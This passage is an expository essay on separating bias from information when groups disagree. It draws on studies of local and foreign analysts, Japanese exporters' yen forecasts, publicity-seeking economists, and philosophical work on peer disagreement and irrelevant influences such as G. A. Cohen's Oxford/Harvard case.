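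Together these changes worked like a large-scale exchange check, since they gave local and distant analysts more of the same evidence. After 2000, local analysts were no more likely than distant ones to beat the median. Bernile and colleagues used three measures of accuracy, and the remaining local advantage was too small to distinguish from zero on any of them. The drop was statistically clear on only one of the three, partly because the earlier advantage was so small. The result still favors information as the explanation, because a disclosure rule probably would not have closed the gap if it had come from a bias shared by distant analysts. However, all three measures compare analysts with one another, so they can't show whether distant analysts improved or local ones lost their private briefings.

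Some local information was still useful after the reforms, but it went out of date faster. Bernile and colleagues also studied the trades of institutional investors from 1999 to 2010. Within the quarter of the trade, the local stocks that investors bought outperformed the local stocks they sold by 0.21 to 0.34 percentage points after commissions. Their trades in distant stocks showed no reliable gain.

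Analysts can get local knowledge from colleagues as well as from management. Chen, Mayew and Yan (2022), in *Equity analyst social interactions and geographic information transmission*, found that analysts forecast more accurately when more of their office colleagues covered other companies in the same area, especially when they had less access to management themselves. But colleagues can also make the analysts in an office more alike, which reduces what each one adds to an average.

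### Where foreign analysts do better

Most studies find that local analysts forecast better than foreign ones, although *Local versus foreign analysts forecast accuracy* (2022) describes considerable debate on the question. In Latin America, however, Bachmann and Bolliger found in *Who are the Best?* that foreign analysts produced more timely and more accurate forecasts.

One possible reason is that foreign analysts know things that local ones don't, such as how an industry works in other countries. *Does Foreign Experience Matter for Analysts’ Forecasting Performance?* (2026) reports that analysts in China with foreign experience tended to forecast earnings more accurately. This is weak evidence for the movers check, because people who get the chance to go abroad may already have been better analysts.

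Another possible reason is pressure from employers. Many analysts work for banks that also earn fees by arranging companies' share sales, and a bank that wants a company's business has a reason to speak well of it. Lai and Teo studied recommendations to buy or sell stocks in emerging markets. They found that local analysts were more optimistic than foreign ones and linked the difference to investment banking pressure. They concluded that neither smarter foreign analysts nor better-informed local ones could fully explain why the two groups' recommendations performed differently.

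Malloy found a different pattern in the United States. Analysts whose firms had handled a company's share sales were known to recommend its stock too favorably, but this bias was concentrated among analysts who worked far from the company. The interest check therefore casts doubt on local analysts in emerging markets and distant ones in the United States. Recommendations are also easier to bias than earnings forecasts, because the next earnings report can reveal a biased forecast. Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem when forecasters have a stake in the outcome itself, as exporters do when predicting an exchange rate.

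### The same forecaster at home and abroad

Banks and research firms also forecast countries' inflation and growth, which allows a more direct test of information against bias. Benhima and Bolliger (2025), in *Do Local Forecasters Have Better Information?*, used monthly forecasts for 51 countries from 1998 to 2021. They called a forecaster foreign if it had neither its headquarters nor a subsidiary in the country. Many banks forecast several countries, so Benhima and Bolliger could compare a bank's forecasts for countries where it was local with its forecasts for countries where it was foreign. Only 86 of about 750 forecasters made both local and foreign forecasts, but they supplied 60% of the data.

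Foreign forecasters' typical error was 9% larger than local forecasters' for current-year inflation and 6% larger for growth, or about 0.04 percentage points in each case. They also updated their forecasts 10% to 12% less often, but this didn't explain their larger errors, because the gap was the same when Benhima and Bolliger counted only forecasts that had just changed.

Benhima and Bolliger then tested whether the foreign forecasters were more biased. A forecaster who overreacts to news tends to be too high after raising a forecast and too low after cutting it. They found no significant difference between the groups in this tendency, or in how long forecasters expected a change in inflation or growth to last. The groups also had the same average errors, overestimating inflation by about 0.02 points and underestimating growth by about 0.04.

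Another test was for differences in information. A misleading public report should mislead people more when they have little information of their own to set against it. The average foreign forecast did respond more strongly to errors in public news, as expected if foreign forecasters knew less privately. Like the Bias-Information-Noise model, the tests need known outcomes. They are also designed to detect habits that persist over many years, so they could miss a mistake that one group made in a single year.

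The advantage came from being present in the country, whatever the forecaster's nationality. A bank with only a subsidiary there forecast about as well as one with its headquarters there. This comparison is like a movers check that uses offices instead of people, but the data show only where the offices were in 2021, not when they opened. Language may matter too. When Benhima and Bolliger added the distance between languages to the analysis, the remaining foreign disadvantage was no longer statistically significant.

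The gap between local and foreign forecasters also widened from January to December, as partial figures for the year came out. Local forecasters seem to find and use published figures sooner. This helps reconcile these results with the US ones, where better disclosure removed most of the local advantage. Analysts in different US states share a language and a regulator, while a foreign forecaster may struggle with a public document. The local advantage was smaller for forecasts of the following year, and one of the two measures no longer showed a clear difference for growth.

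### How much weight each group earns

Investors don't always give more weight to the better-informed group. Jia, Wang and Xiong (2013), in *How Local and Foreign Investors React to Public News*, studied Chinese companies whose shares traded separately in mainland China and Hong Kong. Local investors reacted more to forecast revisions by local analysts, and foreign investors reacted more to revisions by foreign analysts, even though both held shares in the same companies. When analysts' past accuracy is known, it is a better basis for weighting their forecasts than group membership.

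The figures from Benhima and Bolliger make a convenient example. The errors of local inflation forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.63 percentage points, and those of foreign forecasts were about 12% more spread out, at 0.71. Squaring these gives error variances of about 0.40 and 0.50. Suppose one local and one foreign forecaster make unrelated errors and neither has a bias. The best weights are then inversely proportional to the variances:

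weight on the local forecast = 0.50/(0.40 + 0.50) = 56%

If the local forecast is 3.0% and the foreign one is 2.4%, the weighted forecast and the simple average are both 2.7% to one decimal place.

In practice, the two errors are related. A jump in oil prices during the summer surprises both forecasters, and no choice of weights removes this shared error. The best weights therefore depend only on the errors they don't share. If the shared part has a variance of 0.30, the local forecaster's own part has a variance of 0.10 and the foreign forecaster's has 0.20, so the weight on the local forecast rises to 0.20/(0.10 + 0.20), or 67%.

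| Shared error variance | Best weight on the local forecast | Typical error with best weights (points) | Typical error with equal weights (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 60% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.30 | 67% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.35 | 75% | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | 100% | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The local forecast alone has a typical error of 0.63 points, so including the foreign one helps in every row but the last. In that row, the foreign forecaster makes all of the local forecaster's errors and some more, which could happen if they copied local reports and made mistakes in doing so. A less accurate forecaster who has some independent evidence still deserves weight. The exact weight matters little. Compared with the best weights, equal weights raise the typical error by at most 0.02 points in these examples, while ignoring the foreign forecast can raise it by 0.16.

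The number of forecasters in each group also matters. Almost three quarters of the forecasts in this survey were local, about three for every foreign one. Suppose the shared variance is 0.30. If the rest of each person's error is unrelated to everyone else's, each local forecaster should get twice the weight of a foreign one, so the local group gets 6/7 of the total weight, or 86%. If instead the members of each group make identical errors, the extra local forecasters add nothing and the local group should get 67%. A plain average of all the forecasts falls between the two, giving the local group 75%.

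These weights correct for differences in accuracy, but they don't remove bias. If past results show that local analysts overestimate earnings by 2 cents a share on average, an investor should subtract 2 cents from their forecasts before pooling. Weights also have to come from a similar setting. Weights based on US forecasts from the 1990s would have favored local analysts too much ten years later, and weights based on most other countries would have favored the wrong group in Latin America. Because earnings are reported quarterly, an investor can discover such a mistake within a few reports and change the weights.

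## Japanese exporters and importers forecasting the yen

Japanese exporters gain when the yen falls, and importers gain when it rises. A manufacturer that sells a machine in the United States for $10,000 receives 2.5 million yen at 250 yen to the dollar but only 1.4 million at 140. A company that buys $10,000 of American grain pays 1.1 million yen less at 140 than at 250. Exporters and importers usually have a larger stake in the exchange rate they forecast than earnings analysts have in the earnings they forecast.

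Ito (1990) found that exporters and importers each leaned toward forecasting the exchange rate that would suit them. The data in *Foreign Exchange Rate Expectations* came from the Japan Center for International Finance in Tokyo, which telephoned currency experts at 44 companies twice a month and asked them to forecast the yen/dollar rate one, three and six months ahead. The panel had 15 banks and brokers, 9 exporters, 6 general trading companies, 5 importers, 5 life insurers and 4 securities companies. The working paper behind the article, Ito (1988), covers 51 surveys from May 1985 to June 1987. During those two years the yen rose from about 250 to about 140 per dollar, and in September 1985 five governments agreed to push the dollar down.

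### Constant offsets and reactions to news

Ito began by assuming that all the companies see the same news and interpret it in the same way. Each forecast then has three parts:

forecast = common forecast + company's offset + random error

The panel's average contains the same common forecast, so subtracting the average from a company's forecast removes it. This leaves the company's offset plus random error, and averaging over 51 surveys removes most of the error. The analyst doesn't need to know how the companies arrived at the common forecast, and the survey did not collect their reasons. To compare industries, Ito treated each industry's average as a single company's forecast.

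Ito then dropped the assumption that everyone interprets news in the same way. Ito let each industry have its own response to recent exchange rate changes, as well as its own offset, and tested which of the two explained why the industry's forecasts differed from the panel's.

Suppose the yen rises 2% before one survey and falls 2% before the next, and the typical company expects a tenth of each movement to continue. It forecasts a further rise of 0.2% and then a further fall of 0.2%. A company that expects half of each movement to continue forecasts a rise of 1% and then a fall of 1%. Its forecasts differ from the typical ones by 0.8 points in opposite directions, so the differences average zero. A company that reacts to movements as the typical company does, but leans one point toward a weak yen, differs by one point in the same direction both times.

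The table shows the offsets Ito found. All figures are percentage changes in yen per dollar, so a plus sign means a weaker yen.

| Horizon | Exporters' offset | Importers' offset | Trading companies' offset | Panel's average forecast | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | +0.65 | −0.52 | −0.54 | −1.4 | −2.1 |
| Three months | +1.29 | −0.08 | −1.02 | −1.4 | −6.0 |
| Six months | +1.83 | −0.43 | −0.91 | 0.0 | −12.0 |

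Exporters' offsets were statistically significant at every horizon, but importers' were significant only at one month. Exporters forecast a weaker yen than importers did, by 1.2 percentage points at one month, 1.4 at three and 2.3 at six. At 200 yen to the dollar, 2.3 points is about 4.5 yen. Differences in how the industries reacted to recent changes were much harder to detect. Only one of six tests on exporters was significant at the 5% level, and only barely.

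Ito called this pattern "wishful expectations", meaning wishful relative to the rest of the panel. Exporters still expected the yen to rise over the following month, but by 0.8%, compared with the panel's 1.4%.

### Why a constant offset suggests bias

A group with better information about the yen should forecast above the panel's average at some times and below it at others, like the informed group in the coin example. Exporters instead leaned toward a weak yen by about the same amount whatever the exchange rate had just done, as we would expect if they shared a bias.

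The inference is uncertain. Lasting knowledge can also produce a constant offset, since anyone who understood in 1985 that the yen was starting a long climb would have leaned toward a strong yen in every survey. Different reactions to news can also be mistakes, because a group may overreact. Ito tested only reactions to past exchange rates, so the test could have missed a difference in how exporters read trade statistics, for example.

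Ito considered private information an unlikely explanation because most important news in currency markets is public. The survey also included a partial version of the exchange check. The day after each survey, the center sent participants the average forecast of every industry, but not the reasons for it. Exporters could see twice a month that they expected a weaker yen than the others did, and the offset still lasted through the two years.

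The evidence for importers is weaker. If interest drove the forecasts, importers should have leaned furthest toward a strong yen, but in forecasts more than one month ahead, trading companies leaned further. Ito argues that this fits the theory because Japan's leading trading companies earned more from imports than from exports. The difference was small, though, with imports bringing in 23.6% of revenue and exports 20.0%. About half of the 44 companies had a significant offset, which is more than the number of exporters and importers combined. Interest in the yen's direction is therefore unlikely to explain every offset.

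### Did the forecasts fail on accuracy?

At one month, importers expected the yen to rise 1.9% on average, close to the actual rise of 2.1%, while exporters' forecasts were off by 1.3 percentage points. At longer horizons, every industry forecast badly. Over six months the yen rose 12% on average, but the panel expected almost no change, and even the closest industry was off by about 11 points.

Importers' success may have been luck, since they leaned toward a strong yen in a period when the yen rose sharply. *Short-run and Long-run Expectations of the Yen/Dollar Exchange Rate* (Ito 1993) follows the survey until August 1993. From June 1987 to June 1989 the yen showed almost no trend, but the panel kept expecting it to rise and overestimated the one-month change by 1.2 points. If each industry still differed from the panel average by as much as before, exporters would have overestimated the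 change by about 0.6 points and importers by about 1.7. Importers would then have done worse than exporters, so a two-year record cannot show which industry's lean was the error.

The offsets persisted. Elliott and Ito (1998), in *Heterogeneous Expectations and Tests of Efficiency in the Yen/Dollar Forward Exchange Rate*, extended the data to May 1996 and found that 17 of 42 companies differed significantly from the average at one month, 13 at three months and 12 at six. Chance alone would produce about two at each horizon. Nearly all the companies also had more variable errors than someone who always predicted no change.

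### Biased beliefs, planning rates and strategic answers

An exporter's staff may forecast a weaker yen than others do because they really expect one, which is a *biased belief*. They may instead expect what everyone else expects but gain something by giving a different number, which is *strategic reporting*. A company might also report the figure it uses for budgeting, which is neither a sincere forecast nor an attempt to influence anyone.

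Ito took the budgeting possibility seriously. Japanese manufacturers and trading companies usually set an in-house exchange rate for their sales departments' accounts, and may set it slightly weak to encourage sales staff. That rate could influence even respondents who don't work in sales.

The exchange rates that companies use for planning tend to lag behind the market. In *What determines firms’ predicted exchange rates?*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied the yen/dollar rates that companies predict in the Tankan, the Bank of Japan's quarterly business survey of about 9,000 companies. In December 2025 a dollar cost 155.89 yen, but large companies' predicted rate was 145.4. Companies generally predicted too strong a yen when it was falling, from 2013 to 2015 and from 2021 to 2025, and too weak a yen when it was rising, from about 2007 to 2012. A slow response to the market explains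 both errors, whereas exporters' wish for a weak yen would explain only the second.

A lag of this kind could have made exporters look wishful in 1985–87, because older exchange rates were always weaker. But the lag would have to be short, since a rate set six months earlier would have been about 12% too weak on average, whereas exporters' one-month forecasts were for a yen slightly stronger than the current rate. Exporters were clearly following the market, so a planning rate can at most have shifted their answers a little.

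Exporters might also have forecast a weaker yen than they really expected, hoping that the panel's published average would persuade traders to sell yen and so make the forecast come true. Ito doubted this. One company among 44 has very little influence, and even if all nine exporters had raised their answers by 1.3%, the average would have moved by only about 0.3%. The center also kept respondents' identities secret, which makes collusion difficult. And if traders suspected manipulation, they would ignore the survey, so lying would be pointless.

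Forecasters' own trades are a good way to tell sincere answers from strategic ones. An exporter that expects a weak yen should be willing to hold its dollars, while one that is only pretending should sell them. The survey didn't record the companies' trades, but Elliott and Ito calculated what each company would have earned by betting on its own forecasts. On one-month forecasts, 34 of the 42 would have made money, though the profits were small and varied widely. They take this as a sign that respondents answered seriously. The calculation doesn't separate exporters from the other companies, so it can't show whether exporters in particular did.

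Forecasters may also bias their forecasts deliberately because mistakes in one direction hurt them more. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that standard tests can hardly distinguish such a forecaster from an irrational one. But exporters usually lose money when the yen is unexpectedly strong, so a cautious exporter should lean toward forecasting a strong yen, and these exporters leaned toward a weak one.

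### Forecasting for publicity

Economists who forecast US growth are a clearer example of strategic reporting. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) explains these forecasters' disagreements with a model in which they all have the same beliefs. In the model, employers pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for publicity. Forecasters who turn out to be exactly right share the publicity.

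Suppose 60 forecasters all agree that growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. If only accuracy counts, they all forecast 2%. Now suppose only publicity counts, and those who forecast correctly share it equally. If all 60 forecast 2%, each has a 50% chance of a sixtieth of the publicity, while anyone who switched to 3% would have a 25% chance of all of it. Forecasters keep switching until 30 say 2%, 15 say 1% and 15 say 3%, at which point every forecast has the same expected reward. Half of them then publish a number they think is less likely than 2%, even though none of them holds a false belief.

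When both accuracy and publicity count, the model predicts that forecasters whose employers value accuracy most will stay near the average, while those whose employers want publicity will move to the extremes. Laster and colleagues tested this with 1,197 December forecasts of the next year's real growth, from 1976 to 1995, in *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. The newsletter names its forecasters and honors the most accurate one at an annual dinner. The 129 participating organizations included banks, securities firms, industrial corporations and independent forecasters, who sell their own expertise and have the most to gain from being noticed.

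Independent forecasters were on average 0.82 percentage points away from the newsletter's average forecast, compared with 0.37 for industrial corporations. Banks were also close to the average, and securities firms were further away. The type of employer explained only about 10% of the variation in distance from the average.

The evidence is indirect. Independent forecasters also had the largest errors, as the model predicts, but they would have had large errors if they were less skilled. Laster and colleagues discuss a rival explanation, that forecasters are overconfident and give the average too little weight. This could also produce extreme forecasts, and the data do not rule it out.

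The study of Blue Chip forecasters did not find wishful expectations. When forecasts above and below the average were allowed to cancel out, employer type explained less than 1% of the variation. This does not contradict the results from Tokyo, because exporters and importers benefit from opposite movements in the yen, while the Blue Chip forecasters did not divide neatly into those who would gain from strong growth and those who would not.

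### What averaging does to opposite interests

Forecasters who seek publicity do little harm to the average forecast. When too many forecast high, forecasting low becomes more rewarding, so the extremes tend to balance. Over the whole period, the newsletter's average was more accurate than 37 of the 38 organizations that had forecast often enough to compare, and its typical error was 22% smaller than the average forecaster's.

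Wishful expectations don't balance out among exporters, because they all gain from the same outcome. Their bias cancels only if the survey also includes people with the opposite interest. Exporters expected the yen to rise 0.8% over one month, and importers expected 1.9%. The midpoint, 1.4%, is almost the same as the whole panel's forecast. A survey of exporters alone would have given 0.8%. Similarly, a survey on AI risk that reached only AI companies' staff would reflect one set of interests.

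The two industries also need equal weight, since averaging the 9 exporters and 5 importers individually gives a rise of 1.2%. Even then, the leans cancel only if they are about the same size. At six months, exporters leaned about four times as far as importers, and the midpoint was still 0.7 points weaker for the yen than the panel's forecast.

As with earnings forecasts, an analyst could instead subtract each group's past offset before pooling. At one month, this means taking 0.65 points off the exporters' forecasts and adding 0.52 to the importers'. But this only brings both industries to the panel's average, and any error that all 44 companies shared remains. At six months, the gap between exporters and importers was 2.3 points. If their errors were unrelated, that gap would suggest an error of about 1.1 points for their midpoint, but the actual error was more than 12 points.

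## Philosophers trained at Oxford and at Harvard

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, the idea that some sentences are true purely because of what their words mean ("All bachelors are unmarried"), while the truth of others also depends on how the world is ("Some bachelors are rich"). In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), Cohen observed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction and those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. As Vavova recounts in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), Cohen saw that he would have rejected the distinction if he had gone to Harvard, which disturbed him because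 having studied at Oxford is "no reason to think that the distinction is sound".

The two schools disagree along group lines, as exporters and importers did over the yen, but no outcome will ever settle this question, so the accuracy check is unavailable. The two sides have in effect already done the exchange check. "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", by the Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine, attacked the analytic-synthetic distinction in 1951, Oxford philosophers replied, and the disagreement remained. It is therefore unlikely that one side simply lacked the other's evidence. Selection is also an unlikely explanation, at least for Cohen, whose reasons for choosing Oxford had nothing to do with the distinction. His choice was almost random in that respect, which suggests that the school itself shaped his belief.

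Oxford may have led its students to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction by teaching them a method. According to *Jerry Cohen an appreciation*, orthodox analytic philosophy in Britain at the time worked by paying close attention to how people use words. Someone who works this way already treats questions about words as separate from questions about the world, which is close to accepting the distinction. This habit may have helped Oxford philosophers see something real, or it may have given them an assumption that few thought to question. Only argument can decide which, and philosophers disagree about what someone in Cohen's position should believe in the meantime.

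### Whether the cause of a belief matters

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with an example in which he believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers the baby's name, Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Studying at Oxford helped cause Cohen's belief but is not a reason for it. Vavova calls such a cause an *irrelevant influence*, meaning that it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The same fact can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. A woman's birth in San Francisco may have shaped her opinions on gay rights without making them more or less correct, but it is relevant to her belief about where she was born.

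Nearly every belief has some irrelevant influence behind it, so if such influences always undermined beliefs, hardly any belief would survive. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, went to the other extreme. If Cohen has good arguments for the distinction, they are just as good after he learns why he came to accept them, and he can count himself lucky to have gone to the right school. Vavova replies that this would excuse too much. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine ought to doubt it, even though hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine. (The capital is Augusta.)

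Cohen was uneasy with both extremes and suggested setting the puzzle aside. A reviewer of his book in New Left Review found it strained to call such beliefs irrational, since few people would accept that label just because a case they had not yet heard might be equally strong. But this objection is weak here, because Cohen had heard Harvard's case.

Another defense holds that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable conclusion, so Cohen could have been reasonable at either school. Miriam Schoenfield defends this view of evidence, but thinks Cohen's discovery may still give him reason to suspect that he fell short of his own standards. Wishful thinking, for example, can lead someone who values consistency into contradictory beliefs.

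White accepts that Cohen has something to worry about, but thinks the worry comes from disagreement. In a variation that Vavova discusses, Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any students it had would reject the distinction. White grants that this undermines Cohen's belief. One explanation is that Harvard's professors are able and well informed, and would make a strong case to their students. On this explanation, Cohen should worry because capable philosophers disagree with him, and learning about Oxford's influence adds little to that worry.

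Vavova objects that an influence can be a reason for doubt even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, their agreement would not remove the reason to doubt it. White could answer that people who had escaped the brainwashing would disagree. But someone could disagree with any belief, so if merely possible disagreement counted as a reason for doubt, we would have to doubt everything. Vavova seems to be right.

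Vavova draws her own test from an imaginary experiment. Participants watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. One participant finds the data overwhelming and buys a dog for Grandma. The experimenters then reveal that hidden cues in the video pushed half the participants toward this conclusion, but they refuse to say which half. The participant can't reasonably reply, "Pet therapy works, and I believe it works, so luckily I was in the other half," because that reply relies on the belief in question. Anyone, including the experimenters, might be under some hidden influence, but the experimenters have no evidence that they are, while the participant has learned that the chance is 50%.

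Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason doesn't rest on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. A stricter rule would require people to revise a belief unless they had independent reason to think they were reliable. White and Vavova both reject that rule because it leads to general skepticism. Nobody can check all their beliefs at once without relying on some of them. Vavova's rule avoids this problem because it requires positive evidence of error.

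Cohen arguably had such evidence. He thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers, and his years at Oxford did not change his mind. If the question has a right answer, one school was leading its students to the wrong one, and nothing apart from the distinction itself suggested that it was Harvard.

Suppose Cohen sets the distinction aside and gives each school a 70% chance of leading its students to the right answer, with unrelated errors. The chance that Oxford is right and Harvard wrong is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the chance of the reverse is also 0.21. Since the schools disagree, exactly one of them is right, so Cohen should give each a 50% chance. Any other figure gives the same result if it applies to both schools.

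The result changes if the schools differ. Vavova imagines that Quine was extremely charismatic and that A. J. Ayer, at Oxford, was boring, so Harvard's students were more likely to be swayed by their teacher's personality. If this lowered Harvard's chance of being right to 60%, the two products would be 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and Cohen could remain 61% confident.

### Disagreement between equals

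Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, considers two friends who use the same evidence to judge a claim, such as whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s. Each counts the other as a *peer*, someone equally good at judging such claims. Elga holds that if they reach opposite conclusions, each should give the other's conclusion the same weight as their own, so if one was 90% confident and the other 10%, both should move to 50%.

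Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* rejects this view but gives an example that makes it seem obviously right. Two people each read their own thermometer, and the two thermometers have been equally reliable in the past. One shows 68 degrees and the other 72. Neither person can reasonably trust their own thermometer over the other just because it is theirs.

Elga's main argument is that people who don't give a peer's view the same weight as their own can rate themselves above that peer without evidence. Suppose two friends who consider each other peers disagree about 100 claims, and one always thinks, "I am 70% likely to be right." That friend would then expect to have been right about 70 of the claims and the other right about 30, and could claim to be the better judge without checking a single answer.

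David Christensen is also sympathetic to moving one's view toward those of peers who disagree, and both he and Elga want people to judge a peer's reliability without relying on the disputed reasoning. Otherwise an Oxford philosopher could argue that the analytic-synthetic distinction is sound, that Quine denies it, and that Quine is therefore a poor judge of it. A person with no training could dismiss every expert in a field in the same way.

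Elga acknowledges that the view seems to have unwelcome consequences. Someone with 99 peers would give their own careful thinking only 1% of the weight and might as well take a poll. Philosophers disagree about almost everything, so they would have to suspend judgment about almost everything. Elga answers that people who disagree about a controversial question usually disagree about many related ones too, and so tend not to count each other as peers. Cohen and a Harvard philosopher could both give this answer, since views on the distinction go together with views on meaning and necessity. Each school would then discount the other because of the same underlying dispute.

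Kelly thinks that giving two opinions equal weight neglects the evidence they were based on. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 20% likely. One friend reads it correctly and says 20%, and the other misreads it and says 80%. With equal weight, both move to 50%. If they had held the same two opinions but the evidence had made the claim 80% likely, they would also have moved to 50%, so the evidence no longer affects where they end up. Kelly once held that how far each friend should move depends on whose opinion better fitted the evidence. His later Total Evidence View counts both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees, so the friend who read the evidence correctly may stay closer to 20%.

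Kelly also doubts that evidence always determines one exact figure. If 70% and 68% are both reasonable and two people already know this, they don't seem to have to change their estimates when they meet. Kelly's view is a plausible account of what the friends ought to believe, but it gives them little help in finding out, because the one who misread the evidence also thinks they read it well.

### How much one more agreeing expert adds

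Cohen had many allies at Oxford and many opponents at Harvard. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses how much such numbers should matter to an outsider choosing between experts. The outsider can look at the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and past record, and at how many other experts agree with them. Goldman thinks the past record may be the best guide, but philosophers have no such record on questions like this one, so counting how many experts agree can seem like an easy substitute.

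Suppose an expert, X, endorses a claim, and a second expert, Y, then agrees. Goldman measures what Y adds with a ratio:

(chance that Y agrees if the claim is true, given that X endorses it) / (chance that Y agrees if the claim is false, given that X endorses it)

The outsider multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio. With more experts, both chances are calculated given that everyone already counted agrees. In the table, the outsider starts at 50% and X is right 80% of the time, so X's endorsement alone raises the outsider's confidence to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1.

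| How Y forms an opinion | Chance Y agrees if the claim is true | Chance Y agrees if it is false | Ratio | Outsider's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently and is right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |
| Copies X half the time and otherwise judges independently | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Always copies X | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Agrees with X 80% of the time, whether or not X is right | 80% | 80% | 1 | 80% |

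A pure follower has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y's disagreements with X are unrelated to the truth. To add something, Y must be more likely to reject the claim when X is wrong than when X is right. Y might meet this condition by running a separate experiment, or by examining X's reasons and being ready to find fault with them.

Students at one school may be much like followers. Suppose the prevailing opinion at a school has a 60% chance of being right, and each student has a 90% chance of adopting it, whether or not it is right. One student's opinion should raise an outsider's confidence in that opinion from 50% to 58%. A second student who agrees raises it to just under 60%, and further students can't raise it above 60%. Correlated errors similarly limit the effective number of forecasters. If the two schools disagreed, and Oxford had trained ten times as many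 philosophers as Harvard but its prevailing opinion was no more reliable, an outsider should still be about 50% confident in each side.

Students' opinions could be stronger evidence when they differ from their teachers'. Suppose 5% of students reject their teachers' opinion when it is right and 20% reject it when it is wrong. A Harvard graduate's acceptance of the distinction would then multiply the odds in its favor by 4 (0.20/0.05), while an Oxford graduate's acceptance would multiply them by only about 1.2 (0.95/0.80).

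Some philosophers deny that dependent opinions are worthless. Coady's *When experts disagree* argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* answers a related objection that Jennifer Lackey raised in 2013. Lackey points out that people often depend on others critically, which she calls *autonomous* dependence. For example, a student who copies a classmate's exam answer may check the answer, or at least check that the classmate is usually right, and then the copier's agreement provides some additional support. A student who copies blindly is irrational and so is not the classmate's peer, which already explains why the copied answer adds nothing. Lackey concludes that we don't need a separate rule to discount dependent opinions.

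Goldman's ratio can handle the critical copier. Suppose the classmate is right 80% of the time, and the copier catches half of the mistakes and never changes a correct answer. The copier then agrees with all of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, and the copier's agreement raises an outsider's confidence from 80% to 89%. So part of the dispute is about which opinions to call dependent.

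Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational but the number of people on each side doesn't matter. One person determines the sex of chickens from their head movements, and millions of others do it from the way the chickens strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the one person calls a chicken female and the millions call it male, an outsider should be 50% confident that it is female. This holds even if the millions have never met and each discovered the method alone. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond a single answer, because anyone who knew their method could have predicted the other answers from that one.

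Barnett therefore defines dependence by whether an outsider could have predicted the agreement. By this standard, the opinions of two Oxford philosophers who had never spoken could still count as nearly one if they had learned the same method and applied it the same way. But Lackey's point holds for graduates who tested what their teachers told them, because they might have disagreed. Harvard also had such graduates, so crediting them does not obviously favor either school.

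### Social position as a source of knowledge

This section has so far treated where a person studied as at most a source of error, but *standpoint theory* holds that a person's place in society can also be a source of knowledge. Feminist philosophers, including Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding, developed it from Marx's idea that workers are better placed than owners to understand capitalism. People with little power often have to understand those above them as well as their own lives, while the powerful can manage without understanding those below. In its most defensible form, the theory holds that people achieve a standpoint by comparing their experiences and working out what explains them, so belonging to a group is not enough to know better.

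The term "sexual harassment" is a good example. In 1975, after Carmita Wood left a job at Cornell University because of a professor's unwanted advances, a group of women in Ithaca, New York, compared their experiences at work, found them similar, and chose this term for them. Many employers had treated such incidents as private matters or flirting. If someone had asked secretaries and managers at the time how common the problem was, the secretaries would probably have given a higher figure, and that figure would have deserved more weight because their position gave them evidence that the managers lacked.

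Goldman mentions feminist philosophers' related concern that a discipline may fail to collect certain evidence, or to recognize its importance, when it excludes some viewpoints or has too few people who hold them.

The main objection is that a social position brings interests and blind spots along with evidence. Managers can also claim to know things that secretaries do not, and members of the same group often disagree. We need evidence that people in other positions can assess to decide which position gives the better view of a question, and once they have that evidence, they no longer seem to need to consider anyone's position. Defenders can reply that position still explains who found the evidence first and who was likely to miss it. This seems to justify seeking out the views of people in different positions, but not accepting what they say without checking.

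Cohen had raised a different objection in his first published paper. According to a memoir published by the British Academy, the paper asked whether people's social roles should determine what they believe. Cohen argued that human freedom requires people to form beliefs as human beings, rather than attributing their beliefs to a role. But a person can accept this and still learn something from a role, such as being a secretary.

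Standpoint theory gives Cohen little reason to favor Oxford's view of the analytic/synthetic distinction. Oxford graduates had no relevant experience of the world that Harvard graduates lacked, unless the Oxford method was itself a way of noticing facts about language. The theory does give him reason to ask who was missing from both departments, because comparing Oxford with Harvard would not reveal an assumption they shared.

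### Cohen's answer under each view

Suppose Cohen is 90% confident that the distinction is sound and meets a Harvard philosopher who is 90% confident that it is unsound. The views differ on how Cohen should respond.

| Whose view | Cohen's confidence after the meeting | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | 90%, if his arguments are good | A flaw in the arguments |
| White | Lower, to the extent that the disagreement itself requires | Harvard philosophers changing their minds |
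| Vavova | About 50%, if the schools are equally good | Independent evidence that one school trains people better |
| Elga and Christensen | About 50%, if the other philosopher is a peer | Independent evidence that one of them judges such questions better |
| Kelly | Between 50% and 90%, if the arguments support 90% | A better assessment of the arguments |

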